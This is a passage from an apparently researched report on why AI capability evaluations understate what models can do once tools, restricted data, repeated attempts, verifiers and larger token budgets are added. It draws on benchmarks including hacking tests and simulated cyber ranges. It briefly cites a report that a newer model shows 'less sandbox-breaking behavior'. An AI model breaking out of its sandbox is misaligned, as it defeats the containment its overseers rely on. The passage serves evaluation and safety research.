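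For example, in tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra started with a program for finding its way through the maze. It added the rules of combat in a second program and the movement of the patrols in a third. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

The harness gave Astra a general way to run code but no maze solver, and the model made its own specialised tools while it played. A list of the tools supplied in an evaluation can therefore understate what the system had available by the end of an attempt. The value of a code interpreter also depends on how well the model can program.

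ARC Prize attributes the results in PRO-LONG to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad and their results are therefore not directly comparable. ARC Prize gives no score for these runs, and the number of points the interpreter added can't be determined from them. Astra had already reached 99.9% on the Semi-Private games with better memory alone, so there was little left to gain.

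Searchable records are also moving into ordinary products. OpenAI launched Astra with an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model search earlier context windows, including details missing from its notes. OpenAI planned to make this the default for Astra within weeks. If it did, most customers soon had a model that could search its earlier context, with the same weights as at launch.

### Big Sleep and the search for software flaws

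Google's Big Sleep, the example of a systems gain in the first section, used a code browser and a debugger to find a previously unknown flaw in real software in 2024. The code browser lets the model follow a suspicious piece of code to the other parts of the program that use it. The debugger runs the program and shows what happens inside, so the model can check whether a suspected flaw is real. A model that could only read an extract of the code might flag a possible flaw, but it couldn't confirm it.

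Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the gains attributed to tools come mostly from the model. Big Sleep and many other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and the same tools might have achieved little with a weaker model.

More recent results give this objection some support. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in an Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery metrics on Firefox, although earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Astra discovered two unknown flaws during an OpenAI test of its ability to exploit known ones.

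These comparisons are imperfect because Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models, and a model may have read about a published vulnerability during training. Help Net Security also doesn't say whether the tools stayed the same from one model to the next. But changing the model can clearly make a large difference, and good tools don't remove the need for a capable model.

Goemans and colleagues reply that the spread of dangerous capabilities matters as well as their highest level. As better models become widely available, more people can reach a dangerous level by adding tools, even if the most advanced systems still need the most advanced models. They cite several groups outside the large AI companies that have built their own systems for finding vulnerabilities. Code browsers and debuggers are ordinary software, so a developer can at least try its model with them before release.

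### Data and equipment that the developer never had

A developer can't do this with the restricted assets that produce what Goemans and colleagues call asset gain. Their examples include classified data, undisclosed vulnerabilities, data on non-public pathogens, specialised sensors and government expertise in nuclear physics.

Such assets can supply the same things as ordinary tools. Classified data adds information that the model's weights lack. A government-only cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence, provides feedback. Specialised laboratory hardware could let a model carry out an experiment and measure the result instead of only suggesting one.

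The developer can pay for more tokens or hire people to write a better scaffold, but it can't buy access to a secret database and may not know that the database exists. A substitute made from public data would leave out the material that makes the restricted data valuable. Systems that use the database therefore fall outside F(R₀, t₀), the set of systems the evaluator could have built, as defined in the first section. Any gain from the database counts as a later gain, not a shortfall of the evaluation, even if an agency already held the database on the day of the test.

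Few actors can benefit from such data and equipment, because governments keep them secret or restrict who may use them. The protection is weaker for data than for equipment, because a thief can copy a database and pass it on, while a laboratory is hard to move and needs trained staff.

There is little public evidence on how much restricted assets improve AI models. Goemans and colleagues expect governments to combine models with their own restricted assets, and cite the growing number of partnerships between AI companies and national security institutions. The partnerships show interest, but not how much the models gained. The paper also cites research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. Good data can therefore help a great deal in some cases, but this research is little guide to what a particular secret database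 would add. If the improvement came from training on the data, it also changed the model's weights, which is different from letting a fixed model look things up.

Developers could work with national security authorities, which could test a model together with the restricted assets they hold. Goemans and colleagues recommend such partnerships but doubt that the results would generalise, because these assets differ so much. For example, a test with one agency's data on software flaws would reveal little about what the same model could do in another agency's laboratory.

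## How extra inference compute turns into solved tasks

Anyone can buy inference compute. A customer can use it serially, by giving the model one longer attempt with room to explore an approach, notice a mistake and try something else. They can also use it in parallel, by running many separate attempts at the same task and choosing one of the answers. Many systems combine the two. For example, the AI Security Institute's FrontierMath runs allowed many submissions within one long attempt.

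### Longer attempts and more attempts

In a serial attempt, later work can build on earlier work, so a model that has nearly finished a proof only needs to repair the faulty step. However, an early mistake can shape everything that follows. Parallel attempts each start afresh, which gives the model new chances to avoid the mistake, but they repeat a lot of work and none goes deeper than a single attempt would.

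Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared repeated revision with independent attempts, using Google's PaLM 2 on high-school competition mathematics. They argue that revision suits easier problems, where the first answer is usually on the right track, while harder problems may need a different approach, which favours independent attempts or a branching search. The usual parallel method generates many answers and keeps the one a scoring model scores highest. Choosing the method by difficulty matched its performance with about a quarter of the compute. That saving excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, for which they drew 2,048 answers per problem. Extra compute helped very little on the hardest problems.

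The weights were not strictly fixed in this experiment. Ordinary models of the time were bad at revising their own answers, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 to do it. They expected later models to manage without such special training, and this has largely happened. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues called longer reasoning the dominant way to use extra inference compute. The training happens before release, but afterwards a customer can buy more reasoning by changing a setting.

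Later work found that the choice between serial and parallel methods depends on more factors. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method also depends on which model produces the answers and which model scores them. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one model on 500 competition problems. Serial reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but parallel attempts could reach it up to 1.6 times sooner because they ran at the same time.

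Serial compute also has limits. In *s1* (2025), the gains from longer reasoning eventually flattened or stopped when the model reached the end of its context window, though compaction can delay that point. The context window doesn't limit the number of parallel attempts, so anyone with enough money can run thousands of them.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

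P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. An evaluator who makes only five attempts will see only failures 77% of the time, and could easily conclude that the model can't do the task.

A model that scores 5% on a benchmark with one attempt per task would reach 92% with 50 attempts only if every task had the same p. Suppose instead that half the tasks have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.05, but 50 attempts solve just under 50% of the tasks, and no number of attempts can push the score past 50%. For a given average p, any variation between tasks lowers the score from repeated attempts, because extra attempts add little on tasks the model already solves easily and nothing on tasks it can't solve.

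*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, over up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-bench software benchmark, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt. If every problem had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58%. They actually solved 29.6%, and 250 attempts solved 56%.

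Those gains are still large. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, often follows the formula log(coverage) ≈ ak^b, where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds a roughly similar number of percentage points to coverage over a wide range. One way to understand this is that a model with a chance p of solving a task on each attempt will probably solve it at least once in about 1/p attempts. Ten times as many attempts therefore add tasks on which the model succeeds about a tenth as often.

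### Choosing the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the model's answers is right. To use that answer, someone also has to know which one it is. A verifier is a test, program or model that judges which answer is right.

Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the scaffold returns the first answer it accepts. The probability that this answer is right is

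p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.05 and f = 0.05, the chance that an accepted answer is right is 0.05 / 0.0975, or 51%. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but don't change that chance. Fifty attempts therefore give a right answer about 51% of the time with this verifier, compared to 92% with a perfect one.

The table gives the same probability for other values:

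| Success rate per attempt | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% |

Hard tasks need many attempts, and most of the answers are wrong, so a verifier that is good enough for easy tasks can be useless on hard ones.

Across a whole benchmark, more attempts can make the accepted answers less reliable. On the benchmark where half the tasks have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0, with a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers, 51% of the accepted answers are right after one attempt per task. With unlimited attempts, that share falls to 34%, because the scaffold keeps retrying the impossible tasks until the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

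In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied repeated attempts at short programming problems. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, then graded the accepted programs with a much more thorough set. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. Several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

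Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free compute. That number depends heavily on the penalty. Someone who can easily discard bad answers has more reason to keep sampling than a company that may suffer heavy losses from shipping faulty software.

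Without a verifier, the simplest way to choose an answer is majority voting, which returns the most common one. It fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer appears 5% of the time and one wrong answer appears 30% of the time, more samples only make the wrong choice more certain. Brown and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried choosing among them with majority voting and with scoring models. As the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement in the accuracy of the chosen answers was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

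This is why formal mathematics and programming gain most from repeated attempts. A proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so f = 0 and every increase in coverage raises the score. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, are less strict but take almost no compute to run. For a legal argument or a long-range forecast, the verifier has to be a person, who is expensive, or another model, which may make the same mistakes. Some kinds of hacking are like programming because an attacker can often see at once whether an exploit worked.

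Even in programming, a benchmark can make choosing the right solution look easier than it is. The 56% result on SWE-bench Lite depends on picking out the right fix with the same tests that grade the benchmark, and a programmer with a new bug rarely has such tests. Brown and colleagues also found that the benchmark's tests gave inconsistent results on the same solution for 11.3% of the problems.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

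Extra compute on a serial attempt is sometimes wasted, and on tasks built by Gema and colleagues it lowers accuracy. In one of these tasks, the question mentions an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant statements full of numbers, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In the transcripts, models consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers, apparently trying to use everything in the question.

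DeepSeek's R1 did much worse with five distracting statements, as its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers to the same questions. This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, since a model may write more when it has already made a mistake. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1 showed no such fall. The decline in Opus 4 is stronger evidence that length causes errors because it appeared under both methods.

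This may not apply to much ordinary work. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to mislead models, and found no comparable harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks. On another task, predicting grades, a few worked examples in the prompt largely removed the problem. The models they tested are also from 2025 or earlier.

Longer reasoning can make a model perform worse, so an evaluator who tests it only at its longest reasoning setting may record too low a score. This doesn't limit what other people can achieve with the model, because anyone who notices the problem can choose a shorter setting.

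### A solver built from released models

A system by Johan Land, an independent researcher, combines these methods to solve puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an ARC Prize benchmark that predates the games discussed above. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The solver may submit two guesses.

Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 without training any of them further. It works as follows:

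1. The solver collects eight independent answers. If they largely agree, it skips the remaining attempts.
2. Otherwise it continues to 29 answers. Eight come from models reading the puzzle as text, ten from models looking at a picture of it, and eleven from models writing a program to transform the grid. GPT-5.2 produces 21 of the 29, Gemini seven and Opus one.
3. Three separate runs of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the answers along with the reasoning behind them, and names the two grids it considers most likely. A judge may also put together a new grid from parts of several answers.
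4. A judge's first choice earns two points and its second choice one. The two grids with the most points become the guesses.

ARC Prize ran the solver on its Semi-Private puzzles and announced a score of 72.9% in February 2026. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort scored 52.9% and Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%. Land also compares the solver with a 54.0% score for Gemini 3 Pro, but the leaderboard credits that score to a refinement system by another company, Poetiq, rather than to the model alone.

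The solver beat the best model it used by 20 points, but it cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 alone. Land suspects that failed requests to OpenAI's servers inflated this figure. His own run on the public puzzles cost $19.69 per puzzle.

The public run shows where the gain came from and where the solver fell short. It covered 167 test grids:

| Way of choosing among the candidate answers | Grids solved |
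|---|---|
| Majority vote | 120 |
| Judges, choosing only among the candidates | 127 |
| Judges, also allowed to assemble a new answer | 128 |
| A perfect chooser among the candidates | 144 |

On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another wrong grid, and only one was right. The judges worked out that the uncertainty was about what happens to a pattern at the edge of the grid, and used the two guesses to cover both possibilities, which majority voting could not have done. Overall, though, the judges found only seven of the 24 right answers that the majority vote missed. In another puzzle, water flows downwards in the examples but meets walls only in the test. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges dismissed them as outliers.

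Land ran the solver once on each set of puzzles and didn't test its parts separately, because a full public run cost about $2,400. Nobody knows how much of the 20 points came from making more attempts and how much from using pictures, programs or other companies' models. He reports that having a model improve on earlier hints made the candidates too similar and hurt the results. This suggests parallel attempts work better on these puzzles, though he didn't compare the two approaches at equal budgets.

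One person assembled the final version in December 2025 with help from AI tools, and any large AI company could have afforded to do the same. Most of the 20-point difference is therefore a shortfall, as the first section uses the term, from testing GPT-5.2 without the other two models as tools.

### Why a perfect chooser overstates the gain

The gap between 128 and 144 grids shows how studies that assume a perfect chooser can overstate gains. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. A chooser that picks a right answer whenever at least one of the 210 answers is right averaged 95.2%. Such a chooser would remove 82% of the best single model's errors, averaging the reductions across benchmarks. The paper's subtitle presents this as benchmarks that "miss 82%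 of model performance". Most of its authors work at Martian, a company that sells software for choosing between models.

Fowler and colleagues openly assume that their chooser makes no mistakes and costs nothing to run, and both assumptions matter. The chooser scores 100% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with four options each. Ten random guesses would include the right option 94% of the time, and 210 would practically always include it. A chooser that always recognises the right option must already have the answer, so the 100% score is very weak evidence of the models' ability.

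Lucky guesses are less of a problem when the answer is a number or a program. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and found it sound in over 90% of them.

On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a perfect chooser, which picks a successful attempt whenever any model produces one, raises the score from 40.8% to 74.2%. Guessing can't explain this gain, so the models together did complete many more tasks. Running them all raises the cost per task from $2.61 to $122.89, not including the cost of identifying which attempt succeeded.

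Chance can also inflate the estimates when each model has answered only a few times, because a model that happened to get a question right looks like a specialist in that kind of question. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the perfect-chooser score for one pair of models ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which single answer from each model was used. The real benefit of combining that pair was less than one point. Fowler and colleagues correct for this when they estimate the value of picking the best model for each question in advance. On one programming benchmark, the correction lowers the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%, still well above the best single model's 35.8%.

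Choosers that people can build capture much less of the possible gain. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, trained a program to pick the best model for each question before seeing any answers. The program captured about 9% of the possible gain, and the uncertainty range included zero. The possible gain was small because the best models of 2026 tend to fail on the same questions. Combining models of similar quality did help when their errors overlapped less. Land's results fit this, since 15 of the puzzles that received all 29 attempts had a right answer from only one of the three methods (text, pictures or programs).

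## How scores change when the token budget is raised

Letting a single agent keep working is a simpler way to use more compute on a task than making many attempts and choosing among them. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, whose FrontierMath runs are the worked example in the first section, measured how much scores rise when an agent with a plain scaffold gets a much larger token budget than evaluators usually allow.

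Their main experiment covers six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Every model attempted five benchmarks, with and without feedback on whether each submission was right. The researchers also used results that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had already collected on two hacking benchmarks with a similar set-up, in which the models always learned whether they had succeeded. This brings the total to 12 models, the newest being Claude Mythos Preview.

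| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Practical work at a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming in real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many subjects, without tools | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations, marked against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
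| Capture-the-flag tasks | Break into a small practice system and find a hidden text | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

### The capability curve

McFadyen and colleagues draw a capability curve for each model and benchmark, which gives the score as a function of the tokens used. Let sᵢ be the final score of attempt i, and κᵢ the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The curve for one attempt is

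Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve for the benchmark is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, it gives the share of attempts that produced a right answer within the first t tokens.

With this method, one long attempt also gives a score for every smaller budget. But the curve can never fall, because an attempt still counts as correct even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The curve therefore can't show the kind of harm from longer reasoning that Gema and colleagues found.

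The method also assumes that an agent works similarly in the first million tokens of a long attempt and in an attempt limited to one million. METR (2026) points out that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget, as a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. Nobody knows how large this effect is. If an agent with a small budget would hurry and score higher than the curve shows, the curve overstates the gain from a larger budget.

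To judge whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget, the cap, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

which converts the gain from the last doubling into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if g is below 1, or about 0.3 points in the last doubling. By this measure, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, and so were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks. On HealthBench, every curve had flattened within 16,000 tokens.

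Benchmarks this small can meet the threshold for "still improving" on very little evidence. Five attempts at each of the 12 FrontierMath problems make 60 attempts, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and gives g = 5.5.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The next table compares the score at a typical published budget with the score at the cap, averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

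| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath gain is fewer than two of the 12 problems. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam both differ a lot between models.

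TerminalBench's gain looks small mostly because its token budget rose by only 37%. Relative to the budget increase, its score rose faster than the score on Humanity's Last Exam. The estimate of its typical budget is also generous. Public TerminalBench tests limit time, not tokens, and the limit varies by task from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues worked out how many tokens their own models had used by those limits, and measured the gain from the highest estimate, which corresponds to 3.3 hours. Most tasks get far less time, so the usual shortfall on TerminalBench is probably larger than 1.3 points.

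This also explains the much larger gain reported in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which comes from the same research. There, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. One million tokens is near the bottom of the typical range for both benchmarks (0.9 to 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro). Most of the improvement therefore comes within the range already covered by the public tests with the largest budgets.

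The 25% is probably a relative increase, because AISI also gives about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where the paper's gains are below 12 percentage points. The models' final scores on the two software benchmarks were about two-thirds, so a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 points. That larger figure applies to a SWE-Bench Pro score from a test that stopped after 50 turns, while the 0.3 points apply to a test that allowed 250.

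The flat end of the SWE-Bench Pro curve is weak evidence about whether more tokens could raise scores, because few attempts were still running by then. When the model received feedback, only 0.3% of attempts used the full 30 million tokens. Nearly all the others ended because the model found a right answer or kept submitting the same wrong one. A scaffold that prompted the model to try a new approach might have made use of the remaining budget. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

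### Resubmission and the value of being told

A large token budget helps partly because it lets the model answer again. When McFadyen and colleagues credited a correct answer on any submission, not just the first, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 17.3 points. The gain was about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath.

On HealthBench, resubmission raised scores a lot, but extra tokens raised them very little. Answers are short, and three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain from resubmission, so the useful retries probably fit within the usual budget. Some of that gain may also be luck. A language model marks the answers noisily, and each attempt keeps its highest mark, which tends to be too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise cancels out because errors in both directions are about equally common, but that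 reasoning applies to an average rather than to the highest of several marks.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 if it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, the researchers found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success.

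How much of this carries over to real use depends on whether the user has a verifier that can give the same feedback. McFadyen and colleagues consider the feedback most realistic where a program, a formal proof or a tool's output can show whether an answer is correct, which includes much of hacking. Someone who asks an expert question because they don't know the answer has no such check. On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the benefit, and they could rule out an answer after each rejection.

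The gain without feedback on that exam is more realistic but still overstates what a user would get, because the model gets credit if any of its submissions is right, while a user has to pick one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall. HealthBench scores fell the most, since models often found a good answer and then made it worse. In a small pilot, a language model choosing among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

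Splitting the same budget into ten separate attempts, and giving credit if any of them succeeded, added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench, but at most 6 on the three benchmarks with tools.

### What newer models do with the tokens

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older ones never could, because it fails less often on tasks they could sometimes solve, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately:

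- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which excludes most lucky successes.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful attempt needs on those tasks.

Reach increased on all six benchmarks in the analysis, which excluded The Last Ones because it is a single task. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a FrontierMath problem of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points. The increase was 49 points for the capture-the-flag tasks, 25 for TerminalBench and 19 for Humanity's Last Exam, but less than 4 for SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

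Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks, and the researchers conclude that progress comes mainly from reach and reliability. Their conclusion fits mathematics better than hacking. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, or about 40% as many on tasks that every model could solve. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

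### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks

AISI also asked how many tokens a task requires. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, it compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. The two are related by a power law,

n = A · h^β,

where n is the number of tokens, h is the human time, and A and β are constants. If β is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens.

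AISI gives an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 but doesn't state whether it describes human time as a function of tokens or the reverse. In its examples, a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Tokens therefore grow faster than human time, which suggests that the exponent describes human time as a function of tokens. If so, β is its reciprocal and lies between 1.0 and about 1.4.

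*Think Fast* (2026), which measures the difficulty of questions in both human time and the reasoning tokens a model needs, similarly found that questions that take humans ten times as long take models about 15 times as many tokens. But *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found the opposite on mathematical programming puzzles, where the tokens spent per correct answer grew more slowly than human time. The exponent may differ between fields. AISI's method may also make β look too large, because models solve short tasks more often, and the lowest token count among many successes will tend to be lower than the lowest among a few.

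Suppose a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens and β is 1.2. A ten-hour task then needs about 32 million. A budget of 2.5 million tokens is enough for tasks of up to about 1.2 hours, and 50 million is enough for tasks of up to about 15 hours. With the smaller budget, a model will run out of tokens on the ten-hour task and fail, even if it has the ability to do it. The evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the model lacked ability or tokens.

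AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, an AISI hacking test that would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens.

Token use has since grown. In December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At least half of its runs would have failed under the earlier tasks' limit of 50 million. The simulation had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI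 models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks larger budgets could improve it.

### Time horizons depend on the budget

An agent's ability is often summarized by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a small budget cuts off long tasks, it also shortens the horizon. AISI estimated horizons at an 80% success rate on its hacking tasks. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, the same increase raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

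These increases are six- or sevenfold for 20 times the tokens. If the token budget were the only limit, the power law would predict an 8- to 20-fold increase, so some of the failures on longer tasks probably have other causes.

The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in the set is 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. People have been timed on just over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. According to the same post, success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit are so high that horizons become "impossible to calculate". The later estimate relies on a statistical method that produces a finite number even when a model solves nearly everything. It is safer to conclude that the test had become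 too easy to measure the limits of the best models.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the newer models gained more from the extra budget. If steepness means doublings per month, a horizon that doubles every four months at the smaller budget would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

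AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for some purposes, including its comparison of open and closed models, because results from different years are comparable only under the same limit. However, the resulting trend understates recent progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets across a wide range, which avoids this problem but requires rerunning older models with more tokens.

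### How far the curves continue

On AISI's hacking tasks, the success rate rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds a similar pattern for four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions in Elo points, the system used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds in favour of the higher-rated side.

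The gains from a larger budget can be compared with the gains from making more independent attempts and keeping the best. Among 11 independent attempts by the same agent, the best is ten times as likely to be in a group of ten as to be the one left over, so making ten times as many attempts adds exactly 400 Elo points. Several agents improved faster than that at small budgets, when they could learn from their own earlier work. At larger budgets, their solutions kept improving, but no faster than independent attempts would have.

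Other evidence suggests that the gains eventually stop. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that scores level off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it covers. However, AISI's cyber range results were still improving at 100 million tokens, and it expected Mythos Preview to do better with more.

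The difference may come from how developers train their models. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes two kinds of model. The first benefits from extra compute only up to the amount it used per task in training, while the second keeps improving well beyond that amount. Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were of the first kind, and that companies began to master training the second kind only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. This fits AISI's observation that until about November 2025, extra budget rarely changed results on its hacking tasks. If he is right, a plateau in an older model is poor evidence about a newer one. Outsiders can't check the idea directly, because companies don't publish how much compute they use per training task.

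### Finding a budget that is large enough

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of token budgets, along with the rules on submissions and feedback. A single score leaves out little if the curve has levelled off by the largest budget, but if the curve is still rising, readers can see that the score is a lower bound. METR makes the same distinction and adds that a score "at the plateau" is meaningless for a curve that never levels off.

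AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets". It would increase the budget until the model's reach stops rising, and treat any smaller budget as too small to show that a model lacks an ability. Each new generation of models would need a new minimum. The minimum also depends on the tasks, since a benchmark with many one-hour tasks, a few 20-hour tasks and nothing in between could produce a long flat stretch before the curve rises again.

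Irregular instead proposes measuring the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the token budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at which it is lowest is a good guide to what an attacker with limited money would spend per attempt, but a worse guide to what the model can do at all. If $2 attempts succeed 20% of the time and $10 attempts succeed 30% of the time, each success costs an average of $10 with the cheaper attempts and about $33 with the more expensive ones, but an attacker who needs one of the harder tasks done may be willing to pay the difference.

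AISI could afford the larger budget in its own tests. At 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550. In the first section's terms, the points lost by stopping at 2.5 million tokens are therefore a shortfall of the evaluation, not a gain that only became possible later.

The most demanding tests cost more to run, and some now use hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated score is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97%. It doesn't shorten individual attempts, and evaluators can use the tokens it saves to make them longer. The tool requires more data before stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success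 may be the most important finding in a safety test.

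## Whether the gap shrinks as models improve and inference gets cheaper

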